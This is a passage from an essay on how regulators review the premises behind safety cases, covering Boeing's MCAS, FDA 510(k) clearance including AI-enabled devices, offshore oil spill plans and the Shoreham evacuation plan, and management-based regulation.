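Boeing relied more heavily on this premise as it made MCAS stronger. The original version could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees and worked only at high speed. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

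MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second. At that rate it would reach the old limit in just over 2 seconds and stop before Boeing expected the pilots to react, but it would take more than 9 seconds to reach the new limit. If the pilots reacted in 4 seconds, the stabiliser would have moved only 1.08 degrees, which Boeing thought they could easily overcome. After the redesign, how far the nose dropped depended on how quickly the pilots reacted instead of on the software's limit.

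Boeing had some evidence against the premise. In November 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". The company recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, alongside a typical reaction time of 4 seconds. The test meant that the hazard class could depend on a few seconds, though a single slow response doesn't show how often airline pilots would be slow. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as major. If it had rated it as catastrophic, the acceptable failure rate would have been 10,000 times lower and relying on a single sensor would have broken the rules.

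For extreme manoeuvres, where Boeing rated an MCAS failure as hazardous, it multiplied the chance of a fault by the chance that the aircraft would be in that part of its flight range, which it took as 1 in 1,000. MCAS could then fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet the 1-in-10-million limit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the FAA had meant the 1 in 1,000 for choosing which manoeuvres to test, not for calculating how reliable a system had to be.

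Boeing also reasoned that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would fully correct each before the next. It gave too little weight to the other alarms that a broken sensor would set off at the same time.

### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia with 189 people on board. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors. The first was that assumptions about how crews would respond were wrong, though consistent with industry guidelines. The investigators also criticised the reliance on one sensor, the absence of MCAS from the pilots' manuals, and faulty repair and record-keeping.

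The same aircraft had suffered the same fault the day before. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to switch off the power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. Pilots could therefore stop MCAS, but the safety case required any crew to do so quickly, without a third pilot's help and without having heard of the system.

The FAA's first response was operational. In November 2018 it ordered airlines to add instructions for a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual, without mentioning MCAS. The following month, its analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software. They assumed that 99 in 100 crews would respond correctly. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

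On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. The crew switched off the stabiliser's power, as the instructions required, but could not turn the manual trim wheel, which becomes harder to move as speed increases. The NTSB accepted that MCAS played a central part but criticised Ethiopia's final report for paying too little attention to the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce engine power. Even if that criticism is right, the design left very little room for ordinary mistakes.

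The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. FAA (2021) lists the single sensor and the repeated commands first among the problems the agency wanted resolved. The revised software compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and leaves the pilots enough control to pull the nose up by hand. With these changes, Boeing made a slow pilot reaction less dangerous, much as building on a bluff makes a bad flood estimate less dangerous.

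### What Boeing told the FAA

Boeing told House investigators in 2020 that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA, sometimes called it new, and explained that its range had grown to include low speeds. FAA staff had also seen the stronger version operate during flight tests. The records support much of this.

But Boeing also had a reason to play MCAS down. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS externally as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, because presenting it as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA approved the plan.

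On 30 March 2016, a few hours after Boeing managers approved the stronger MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House investigators could not determine whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

The formal safety documents were not much help either. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no sign that Boeing had updated its safety assessment after it added the low-speed function. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design, and Boeing kept important assumptions in internal records. The FAA had originally kept the authority to approve two safety assessments that covered MCAS. It delegated approval of one to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the other because of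 errors, but delegated approval of the corrected version at the same time.

The House report, by the Democratic majority's staff, called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" and attributed this to regulatory capture, meaning that the agency had come to serve the company it regulated. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put more emphasis on fragmented information. Some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but Boeing had spread the details across many documents and disconnected groups. The review team believed that fully informed FAA engineers would probably have asked for a special analysis of this new use of the stabiliser, and would then probably have discovered that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise the nose.

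I'd expect closer FAA review to have caught the strength of MCAS more reliably than the reaction time.

The 4-second figure came from the FAA's own guidance, so FAA engineers had little reason to question it. After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff drafted a review of how Boeing had certified MCAS. They found gaps in the information Boeing had supplied but no breach of the rules.

### The case for delegation and the 2020 law

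Aviation authorities around the world delegate review and approval, mainly because manufacturers employ the people who know the most about their aircraft. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the delegated work itself. The system also had a very good safety record before the MAX, with US airlines losing one passenger in an accident in more than ten years. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays closely enough involved.

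The MAX partly supports the argument about expertise. In December 2015 one of Boeing's authorised reviewers asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 another Boeing reviewer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. Company staff had identified the main weakness before the FAA did, but nobody passed the concern on.

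A delegated reviewer may notice a bad premise but be poorly placed to act on it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that at least four authorised reviewers knew about the 10-second simulator result and that none had told the FAA. No rule required them to. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the reviewers who responded reported undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's procedures also required reviewers to try to resolve problems internally before involving FAA specialists.

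Congress addressed this in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now review and validate the assumptions about human behaviour before it can delegate the review of a safety assessment for critical features of an airliner's design. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must also approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with them face fines.

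The first of these requirements addresses the four-second premise, and it has affected at least one review. In October 2022 the FAA told Boeing that information was missing or incomplete in the safety assessments for the MAX 7, a smaller version. The information concerned assumptions about human behavior in catastrophic hazards, and the FAA asked Boeing to reassess them.

The pressure on reviewers has been harder to remove. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still influence reviewers' pay and layoff rankings.

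The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing, and in 2025 it renewed the company's authorisation until mid-2028. That September it let Boeing resume issuing some of the final certificates for individual MAX and 787 aircraft, a job the FAA had taken back in 2019 for the MAX and 2022 for the 787. These certificates confirm that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly, so issuing them doesn't involve reviewing the premises of the design.

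### Modified aircraft

The FAA certified the MAX as a modified 737, the 12th variation on a design it first approved in 1967. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must normally show that the parts it changes, and any others the change affects, meet current standards. Unaffected parts can stay under older standards. A changed part can also meet an older standard if meeting the current one would be impractical or add little safety.

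This rule did not require a new review of the angle-of-attack sensor, because Boeing had not changed it from the previous 737 and adding MCAS did not affect how it worked. But MCAS depended on the sensor, so a false reading that had previously caused misleading displays and alarms could now move the horizontal stabilizer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA also examine unchanged parts that can affect the changed ones.

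Boeing's engineers also made an even less reliable comparison. They did not regard MCAS as new, partly because the company had already put a system of that name on a military refuelling tanker. The tanker's version used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation and had limited power over the stabiliser, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the control column. The MAX version lacked the features that had made the tanker's version relatively safe.

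Boeing also obtained an exception from modern standards for cockpit alerts. Its other airliners have a central system that displays faults and helps crews decide which to deal with first. Boeing argued that fitting one to the MAX would be impractical and expensive, and that differences between 737 models could confuse pilots who flew both. The second argument had some merit, because familiarity prevents mistakes, but it depended on MAX pilots having experience with the older model, and airlines such as Air Canada bought the MAX as their first 737.

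The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule. The rule worked well for separate changes but poorly for their combined effects, and the FAA had no criteria for deciding when an old design could no longer support modern safety features.

### Substantial equivalence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical devices that need clearance before sale mainly by comparing them with older products. This route is called 510(k), after a section of the law. The riskiest devices, such as heart valves, must instead go through premarket approval, in which the company must provide scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is reasonably safe and effective. In a 1996 case, the US Supreme Court put the average review at 1,200 hours for premarket approval and 20 hours for a 510(k).

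A company using the 510(k) route has to show substantial equivalence. It first picks a predicate, an older device that is legally on the market. FDA reviewers then ask:

1. Do the two devices have the same intended use?
2. Do they have the same technological characteristics?
3. If not, do the differences raise different questions of safety or effectiveness?
4. If they don't, do the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate?

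A device cannot be cleared through a 510(k) if it has a new use or differs from the older device in a way that raises new kinds of safety questions. Reviewers can ask for laboratory tests and sometimes clinical data. But they judge the new device against the older one, and the FDA may never have established that the older one was safe.

This is possible because Congress, when it gave the FDA these powers in 1976, let devices already on sale stay on the market and serve as predicates. A device from 1980 could be judged equivalent to one from 1975, and a device from 1990 equivalent to the one from 1980. Suppose that each new version of an artificial joint wears 5 per cent faster than the last, a difference small enough for a reviewer to accept. After ten versions, the joint wears 63 per cent faster than the original, although no reviewer has approved a large change.

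A predicate doesn't need to have been successful. The FDA cleared a surgical mesh called ProteGen in 1996, and its maker recalled it three years later because it was injuring patients. Other companies had already used it as a predicate for their own products, which stayed on the market.

### The metal-on-metal hip

DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, began selling the ASR XL hip implant in the United States in 2005. Its metal ball turned in a metal cup, whereas most hip implants had a plastic lining. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route without a clinical trial.

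Writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Brent Ardaugh and two colleagues traced the implant's predicates back through 95 devices and more than five decades. The chain included metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, which surgeons had largely abandoned in favour of metal on plastic. The essential premise was that a metal ball could rub against a shallow metal cup for years without harming the patient. Each clearance depended on resemblance to earlier implants, so the process never required anyone to test that premise in patients.

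It was wrong for this design because, when the ball pressed on the edge of the cup, the surfaces shed particles of cobalt and chromium that could destroy the surrounding muscle and bone. DePuy recalled the implant in August 2010, after about 93,000 patients worldwide had received it or a related version. In British data, about one in eight patients had needed another operation within five years. In 2013 the company agreed to pay roughly $2.5 billion to settle about 8,000 American claims.

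The related version allows a direct comparison of the two routes. It used the same cup but capped the patient's thigh bone instead of replacing the top of it. This version needed premarket approval in the United States, and in 2009, when the ASR XL was already on sale there, the FDA refused to approve this version without more evidence of safety.

Congress meant the 510(k) route to be temporary for high-risk device types on sale before 1976. The FDA was supposed to either require full evidence for them or move them to a lower class. It issued that requirement for metal-on-metal hips in 2016, 40 years after the law passed.

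### The Institute of Medicine's conclusion

The FDA had asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, to review the 510(k) route. Its committee reported in July 2011 that substantial equivalence could not be turned into a test of safety and effectiveness, because the FDA had never systematically assessed the devices at the start of the chains. It recommended that the agency design a replacement, with better monitoring of devices after they go on sale, instead of continuing to modify the route. The committee did not claim that devices already on the market were generally unsafe.

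Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, answered that the agency did not believe the 510(k) route should be eliminated but was open to improving it. The FDA has since tightened parts of the process and encouraged companies to choose newer predicates with good safety records. Congress has kept substantial equivalence as the legal standard.

There is a reasonable case for keeping it. The FDA clears about 3,000 devices a year this way, and many are modest changes to products that doctors have used for decades. A clinical trial for every new syringe or thermometer would be expensive and produce little useful information. Long use is also evidence, if someone collects the results. The argument is much weaker for a permanent implant, whose faults may take years to appear and which a patient can't simply stop using.

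### AI-enabled devices

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices had more than 1,200 entries by mid-2025. Most of the devices help read medical images, and more than 95 per cent came through the 510(k) route. A typical product flags possible strokes on brain scans so that a specialist looks at them sooner. Its maker compares it with an earlier product of the same kind and submits test results on scans not used to train the software.

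These tests examine the software directly, so the process is stronger than comparison alone. But they rest on the premise that the test scans represent the patients and machines the software will be used with. Software that performs well on images from three large hospitals may do worse at a fourth with different scanners.

A chain of predicates can start with ordinary software and lead to AI. In *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2023, Urs Muehlematter and colleagues reported that more than a third of the cleared AI devices they studied descended from devices that did not use AI. Other chains start from better evidence. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image, after a trial with 900 patients. IDx-DR had no suitable predicate, so it went through De Novo, a route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. A later competitor,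 EyeArt, used IDx-DR as its predicate but was also tested in its own clinical trial.

Developers often want to retrain AI software after the FDA clears it, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new 510(k). Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve such changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In its final guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks the company to describe the planned changes, explain how it will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

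Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners and release the retrained version if it still finds at least 92 per cent of cases in a fixed test set. The FDA reviews the test set, the threshold and the retraining method. The company can then release new versions without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

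The FDA examines more engineering here than it would in an ordinary management plan, and patients may get improvements months sooner. But it approves the test before anyone knows the result, and the company decides whether each version has passed. If the test set contains too few children, for example, every later version could pass while missing collapsed lungs in children. When another company uses the device as a predicate, the law limits one kind of drift by requiring the FDA to compare the new product with the version it originally reviewed, not one the maker later changed under its plan.

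## Approving emergency plans and management systems in place of designs

When the FDA approves a company's plan for changing its software, it also reviews the test that each new version must pass. Other agencies have approved plans for handling an accident without checking whether the equipment in the plan would work. The best-documented case is US offshore drilling before 2010, which led to the largest accidental oil spill in history. But reviewing a plan can also stop a project, as when a dispute over evacuation kept a finished nuclear plant on Long Island from ever entering commercial service.

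### Why plans are easier to review

A reviewer can check a plan against a list. The rules for offshore spill plans set out the contents, such as a worst-case volume, a forecast of where the oil would drift and a strategy for responding, and an official could confirm that each was there. Even a company's ability to clean up came down to arithmetic. Under the rules of the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling until 2010, a company credited each skimmer, a machine that collects oil from the surface of the water, with a daily capacity of

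capacity = T × 24 × 0.2

where T is the number of barrels an hour that the manufacturer says the skimmer can pump, and 0.2 allows for darkness, waves and oil that has mixed with water. A skimmer rated at 1,000 barrels an hour therefore counted as 4,800 barrels a day. Anyone can check that multiplication. But it relies on the premise that the skimmer will find enough thick oil to keep its pump busy, which depends on the sea rather than the pump.

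Checking a list also takes fewer specialists than reviewing a design. An agency needs engineers to judge whether a valve on the seabed can cut a steel pipe a mile down, and oil companies want to hire those same engineers, usually for more money. In 2010 the MMS had about 55 inspectors for about 3,000 production facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. Bob Graham, who co-chaired the national commission on the 2010 spill, said the government's regulators were "consistently outmatched" (KUNC, 2011).

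Approving a plan also leaves responsibility with the company. If an agency chooses a valve and it fails, the agency shares the blame. Keeping the company responsible may also be safer, because a company that thinks officials have found all the hazards may stop looking for them.

Regulators who review a design can conclude that an activity is too dangerous to permit. Joseph Hendrie feared that outcome in 1972, when he argued against banning a type of reactor containment that the industry had already built. A reviewer of a spill plan, by contrast, assumes that drilling will go ahead, and a company with a poor plan can rewrite it.

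### Plans for disasters nobody has handled

The sociologist Lee Clarke argues in *Mission Improbable* that some emergency plans have no chance of working but still serve organisations and the public as "symbols of control, order, and stability". Clarke calls these plans fantasy documents. They deal with events that nobody has experience of managing, such as a very large spill or a nuclear war. A city's snow plan is not a fantasy document, because its managers can draw on dozens of earlier storms and find out each winter which parts of the plan failed.

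Planners fill this gap by treating the unfamiliar disaster as a bigger version of a familiar one. In a review of the book, Guillén (2001) gives the example of electricity companies that based their plans for reactor accidents on the storms they deal with all the time. Clarke also describes the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war, which specified who would replace dead managers and what transport would be available. Members of Congress asked who would be left to write letters or pay bills. By making such a comparison, a company can present something nobody understands as a risk it has measured and accepted.

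Guillén explains that these documents come out of conflicts among companies, agencies, courts, local governments and protest groups, each of which wants some assurance. Clarke doesn't think executives invent them to fool everyone else. In a 2010 interview with Grist, Clarke described giving a talk on the subject to regulators and oil industry staff, who disliked it. Afterwards, a man quietly told Clarke that he agreed with the argument, but that people in the business "kind of have to pretend" they could deal with a big spill.

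Clarke's main evidence on oil comes from Prince William Sound in Alaska, where the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 240,000 barrels. Companies there had to have plans for huge spills, but nobody had ever cleaned one up. The accepted strategy was a set of guesses based on smaller accidents, most of which had also gone badly. The spill was at least 120 times larger than the one the contingency plan provided for. According to *Lessons From the BP Emergency Action Plan in Action* (Binder, 2010), the plan treated a spill of 1,000 to 2,000 barrels as the most likely and provided staff and equipment only for that.

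The operators were not ready to carry out even the modest plan. They had disbanded a 20-member round-the-clock response team in 1981, and on the night of the accident the response barge was unloaded for repairs. The barge took more than 12 hours to reach the tanker.

The empty barge was ordinary neglect that an inspector could have found. But the premise that boats could recover most of a large spill would have been wrong even with a full barge. In 1990 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that crews usually recover no more than 10 to 15 per cent of the oil from a major spill.

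Guillén objects that Clarke never settles whether fantasy documents have no effect or make matters worse. In parts of the book, organisations write the plan and carry on as before. In others, they become less vigilant because they believe they can deal with failure. Guillén suspects that the second account is right. The Alaskan evidence fits it, but there is a simpler explanation: the pipeline had gone 12 years without a disaster, and managers may have just been saving money on a team with nothing to do. Clarke also describes disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm, so the argument gives regulators a reason to test plans harder rather than do without them.

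### Shoreham

Clarke also studied the evacuation plan for Shoreham, a reactor that the Long Island Lighting Company built about 60 miles east of Manhattan. The company had nearly finished the plant when the NRC's post-1979 rule began requiring an adequate emergency plan for an operating licence. Long Island is narrow and its bridges to the mainland are all at the western end, so many people living east of the plant would have had to drive towards it to escape.

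In February 1983 the Suffolk County legislature voted 15 to 1 that the area could not be evacuated safely, and refused to take part in any plan. Governor Mario Cuomo backed the county. The company then wrote its own plan, in which its meter readers and line workers would direct traffic and run the evacuation in place of the police.

The licensing hearings examined the premises of this plan in detail. One was that only people told to leave would do so. At Three Mile Island, the governor of Pennsylvania had advised a few thousand pregnant women and small children to leave, and about 144,000 people left. If Long Islanders behaved the same way, families who lived outside the 10-mile zone would fill the roads before those inside it could get out. Another premise was that bus drivers and emergency workers would report for duty instead of collecting their own children. The safety of the plant's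 neighbours depended on these assumptions about human behaviour as much as on the plant's equipment.

The plant had engineering trouble at the same time. In August 1983 the crankshaft of one of its emergency diesel generators broke during a test, and inspectors found cracks in the others. The company could repair the generators and buy new ones, but it could not change the shape of Long Island, which made evacuation difficult.

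In 1986 the company rehearsed the evacuation, and an NRC licensing board later found fundamental flaws in the plan. The NRC responded partly by issuing a rule in 1987 under which reviewers would presume that state and local officials who refused to plan would still do their best in a real emergency, and would generally follow the company's plan. In April 1989 the NRC authorised Shoreham to run at full power.

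By then the company had agreed with the state to close the plant in return for higher electricity rates. It sold Shoreham to a state authority for one dollar, after spending about $5.5 billion on it. The reactor had run only in low-power tests.

Shoreham is evidence against the view that plan reviews are a formality. Clarke may be right that the company's plan was a fantasy document, but its opponents exposed it as one. They had a public hearing, their own experts and a county government whose cooperation the plan needed. Many also opposed the plant for other reasons, including its cost, and fought it through the evacuation plan because the law gave them a say in that plan.

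Massachusetts also refused to plan for an emergency at the Seabrook reactor, just over its border in New Hampshire, but the NRC relied on its new presumption and licensed the plant in 1990.

### The spill plans for the Gulf of Mexico

Nobody outside the MMS had a comparable chance to challenge offshore spill plans. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama appointed in May 2010, found that the plans needed only the MMS's approval. The agency did not send them to other federal agencies for comment, apart from a small number, and the public could not see them even after approval.

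BP had a 582-page emergency plan for the whole Gulf of Mexico and a 52-page one for the site where it was drilling the Macondo well, in water about 5,000 feet deep. The MMS approved the Gulf plans of five oil companies. Mufson and Eilperin (2010) reported in *Lawmakers Attack Plans Oil Companies Had in Place* that one small Texas contractor had written all five, that four discussed protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, and that three gave the phone number of a marine scientist who had died in 2005.

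These mistakes suggest that nobody read the plans closely, but correcting errors such as a wrong phone number would not have helped BP collect any oil. BP's worst-case estimate was also large enough, at 250,000 barrels a day, about four times the highest official estimate of what later came out of the well. In its exploration plan for Macondo itself, BP claimed it could handle a leak of 162,000 barrels a day (New York Times, 2010).

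The weak premise was the amount of oil that BP's contractors could recover. BP claimed nearly 500,000 barrels a day in the regional plan, according to commission text reproduced by IADC, the drilling contractors' association. On 20 April 2010 the well blew out, and the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers. Oil flowed for 87 days. Federal scientists estimated that skimmers collected about 3 per cent of it, or roughly 150,000 barrels, which is less than a third of what BP had said its contractors could recover in a single day. The commission concluded that the capacity in the industry's plans "did not exist".

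According to Binder, Admiral Thad Allen, who led the federal response, said BP's risk assessment was adequate for the assumptions in the plan, but added that "you need to go back and question the assumptions".

The MMS had made many of those assumptions itself. *Worst Case and the Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (Houck, 2010) traces them through a series of environmental reviews. In one review, of 11 planned lease sales in the Gulf, the MMS estimated that 400 to 21,000 barrels would spill over 40 years and that a complete loss of well control would last half a day. Later reviewers relied on the earlier findings. Because the MMS had already judged the likely effects to be minor, it excused many companies in the Gulf from describing how they would respond to a blowout. They could instead certify on a short form that they could respond "to the maximum extent practicable" to a worst-case spill.

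Houck puts much of the blame on a 1986 decision by the White House's environmental council to drop an explicit requirement for federal agencies to analyse the worst case. Industry and government had objected that worst cases were limitless and drew attention away from likelier harms. The objection has some merit, since an agency can't study every imaginable accident. But a blowout was a realistic possibility, as the MMS's own staff had counted 39 of them between 1992 and 2006.

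### The blowout preventer

The MMS and the industry worried little about large spills because they expected the blowout preventer to stop them. The preventer is a stack of valves several storeys high on top of the well. Its last resort is the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cut through the drill pipe and seal the hole. If the ram works, there is no need for equipment that can skim half a million barrels a day.

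The record did not support that much confidence. Binder cites a count of about 15,000 wells drilled off North America and in the North Sea between 1980 and 2006. Crews had to activate a blowout preventer 11 times, and it failed five times. With so few cases, the true failure rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 17 to 77 per cent. Even 17 per cent is far too high for a device treated as the final safeguard. Houck adds that an MMS study had found 117 failures of deepwater blowout preventers in two years, though a total like that includes faults that crews found in routine tests.

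Since 2003, the MMS had required companies to show in each drilling application that the shear rams could cut the pipe they planned to use. At a hearing in May 2010, the MMS engineer who had approved BP's application without this proof testified that he had not asked for it and could not recall anyone telling him to look for it.

Another MMS official testified that the agency "highly encouraged" backup systems for triggering the device but did not enforce this recommendation.

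BP's investigators found a faulty part in one of the two control units that should have closed the ram automatically, and weak batteries in the other. Engineers who examined the recovered device in 2011 concluded that the pipe had buckled and lay partly outside the reach of the blades. Better maintenance would have fixed the batteries, but the off-centre pipe was a design problem, because the ram's designers had assumed that the pipe would hang roughly in the middle.

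### What the commission found about the MMS

According to the commission, the MMS had conflicting jobs. It leased the seabed, collected the revenue and enforced safety, and under political pressure it often put revenue and quick permits ahead of safety. It was also short of money and technical expertise. Under several administrations the agency had tried to require companies to manage their risks under a documented system, but industry opposition delayed the rule until September 2010, five months after the blowout.

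The commission found, however, that the MMS did review engineering, but concentrated on the initial well design and paid far less attention to decisions made during drilling, according to a passage reproduced in *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011). The MMS did not require a negative-pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether oil or gas leaks in. The crew at Macondo ran one and misread the result, which was a major cause of the blowout.

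Four days before the accident, BP asked to set a temporary cement plug 3,300 feet below the seabed. The rules allowed no more than 1,000 feet unless the alternative was at least as safe. An MMS official talked to BP and approved the request in less than 90 minutes. The commission could not tell what, if anything, he had done to compare the two depths.

Macondo only partly supports the charge that regulators approve plans in place of designs. The MMS approved a spill plan whose main claim was false and did not check the shear ram, but it also neglected operating procedures, much as the NRC had before Three Mile Island.

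### Offshore rules since 2010

The government responded with rules on both hardware and management. From October 2010, a professional engineer had to certify each well's casing and cement design, and an independent third party had to verify that the shear rams could cut the pipe. A separate rule that month required every operator to have a Safety and Environmental Management System (SEMS) by November 2011. This is a documented programme covering hazard analysis, changes to equipment, training, maintenance and emergency response. Since 2015, accredited outside auditors have had to check these systems.

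In 2011 the Interior Department split the agency to separate leasing from safety enforcement, which went to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE).

BSEE's 2016 well control rule went further into design. It required deepwater blowout preventers to have two sets of shear rams and, from a later date, a way to centre the pipe while cutting it. These requirements directly addressed the failure at Macondo. The first Trump administration revised the rule in 2019. BSEE maintains that the revision left most of the 2016 rule unchanged, but the Interior Department said in 2022 that it had weakened certain safety provisions. Harvard EELP's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* cites reports that the bureau had granted 1,700 waivers from the original rule by then. The Biden administration tightened the rule again in 2023. A 2024 rule lets BSEE require an independent review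 of a company's submission for equipment new to offshore drilling, according to Safety+Health's *Offshore safety agency final rule bolsters approval process*.

In February 2026 BSEE proposed to reverse parts of the 2023 rule (Federal Register, 2026). Companies would have 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a blowout preventer failure. They would also keep the qualifications of their third-party checkers on file and show them to BSEE only on request, instead of submitting them as they must now. BSEE argues that the longer deadline would save companies from hauling equipment to the surface too early, and that its staff could still ask for the qualifications at any time.

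The proposal would not change what the equipment has to do, but it would end a routine check of the third parties' competence. That check is one of the more useful ones the agency can make, because it relies on the third parties to examine premises that its own staff may not have the expertise to assess. BSEE estimated that the whole package would save the industry $434,412 over ten years, or about $43,000 a year, which is a very small gain for giving up the check.

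The management-system rule has changed less. BSEE (2025) planned in its regulatory agenda to adopt a newer edition of the industry standard on which the rule is based, revise the audit requirements and cover the cybersecurity of control systems.

Two other changes in 2026 matter more. On 10 July the Interior Department merged BSEE with the leasing bureau to form the Marine Minerals Administration, ending the separation that followed the spill. Existing regulations stay in force, and the department expects to save on duplicated management and computer systems (Mondaq, *Establishment Of The Marine Minerals Administration*). The new agency's acting director also runs the leasing bureau. Democrats and environmental groups object that the merger undoes a key reform (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The commission's findings support them, though a merged agency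 could still protect its safety staff if its director wanted to.

In August the department proposed loosening a 2016 rule on exploratory drilling in the Arctic. Schuler (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules* that the department wants to reduce what it considers unnecessary burdens. The changes would affect the requirements for relief rigs, containment equipment and the monitoring of blowout preventers. The 2016 rule required companies to have a second rig available to drill a relief well, the only tested way to stop the flow at Macondo when the blowout preventer failed. It is much harder to meet that requirement with paperwork alone than to promise a response.

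### The case for management-based regulation

SEMS is an example of management-based regulation, which several recent laws on advanced AI also use. Coglianese and Lazer gave the best defence of it in 2003. Their premise was that a regulator can't always write a good rule of another kind, and they compared the types of regulation by how similar the firms are and how easily officials can measure results.

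| | Results easy to measure | Results hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Firms much alike | Prescriptive or performance-based rules | Prescriptive rules |
| Firms very different | Performance-based rules | Management-based regulation |

If a thousand factories use the same boiler, the government can find out which safety valve works best and require it. If they use different processes but all emit smoke through a chimney, the government can limit the smoke. Neither approach works for a hazard that differs from plant to plant and is rarely visible. A meat plant's staff know where raw and cooked products might touch, but an official writing rules in Washington does not. Inspectors also can't test every sausage for bacteria. Coglianese and Lazer argue that in such cases the government should make each firm use its own knowledge to find and control its hazards. Firms may also be more willing to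 follow rules they wrote themselves.

Offshore drilling fits this description fairly well. Wells differ in depth, pressure and rock, companies know far more about them than any agency does, and major blowouts are too rare to measure performance by. A detailed federal rule for every well would be out of date almost immediately.

Regulators struggle to judge a firm's plan because the firm knows more than they do. Coglianese and Lazer recognise that a company may plan badly or never carry out its plan, particularly when safety costs the company more than it saves. Someone then has to tell a thoughtful hazard analysis from one that a contractor copied, which takes some of the expertise the regulator lacks. The approach probably saves an agency more work in writing rules than in enforcing them.

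### Measured effects

The best-known measurement comes from a 2007 study of state toxic pollution laws by the economist Lori Bennear. Fourteen US states had passed laws that made manufacturers examine their use of toxic chemicals and write plans to reduce it. Massachusetts, for example, required a state-certified planner to approve each plan. Companies generally did not have to carry out the plans, so the laws come close to a test of planning alone.

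Bennear used federal data on just over 31,000 factories to compare how emissions changed in states with and without such laws. This design controls for fixed differences between factories and for nationwide trends. Factories subject to a planning law cut their toxic releases by nearly 30 per cent more than the others, and they were also more likely to change their processes to produce less waste. The effect faded about six years after a state adopted its law. One likely reason is that factories identified the cheap improvements in their first plans and had fewer left to find in later ones.

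These figures have weaknesses. Factories report their own releases, and they report them in pounds, so a cut in a mild chemical counts as much as an equal cut in a very poisonous one. They also stop reporting a chemical when their use of it falls below a threshold, and the data then show a drop to zero even if they still release some. In a later study, Bennear estimated that such thresholds could explain up to 40 per cent of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. The same problem could have inflated the 30 per cent difference between states, which is a separate measure.

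Food safety also provides some evidence. The economists Travis Minor and Matt Parrett estimated in 2017 that a federal rule for juice makers had prevented roughly 500 illnesses a year. The rule requires each company to identify the hazards in its own process, but it also requires treatment that cuts the most important germs 100,000-fold. Companies choose the method, and inspectors can check whether it achieves that reduction, so this requirement may account for as much of the benefit as the planning does.

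Both studies are good evidence that making firms plan can change what they do, but they are much weaker evidence about rare disasters. A factory manager who measures a year's solvent losses finds out whether the plan worked and usually saves money on solvent. An oil company can go 20 years without a major blowout whether its plan is good or bad, and nobody can compare 31,000 deepwater wells to find out which kind it had.

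## Rules that make the developer justify the design or the technology

BP had to send its spill plan to a regulator, but OceanGate, which ran the Titan submersible, took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a vessel that no authority had approved. The Titan imploded during a dive on 18 June 2023, killing all five people on board.

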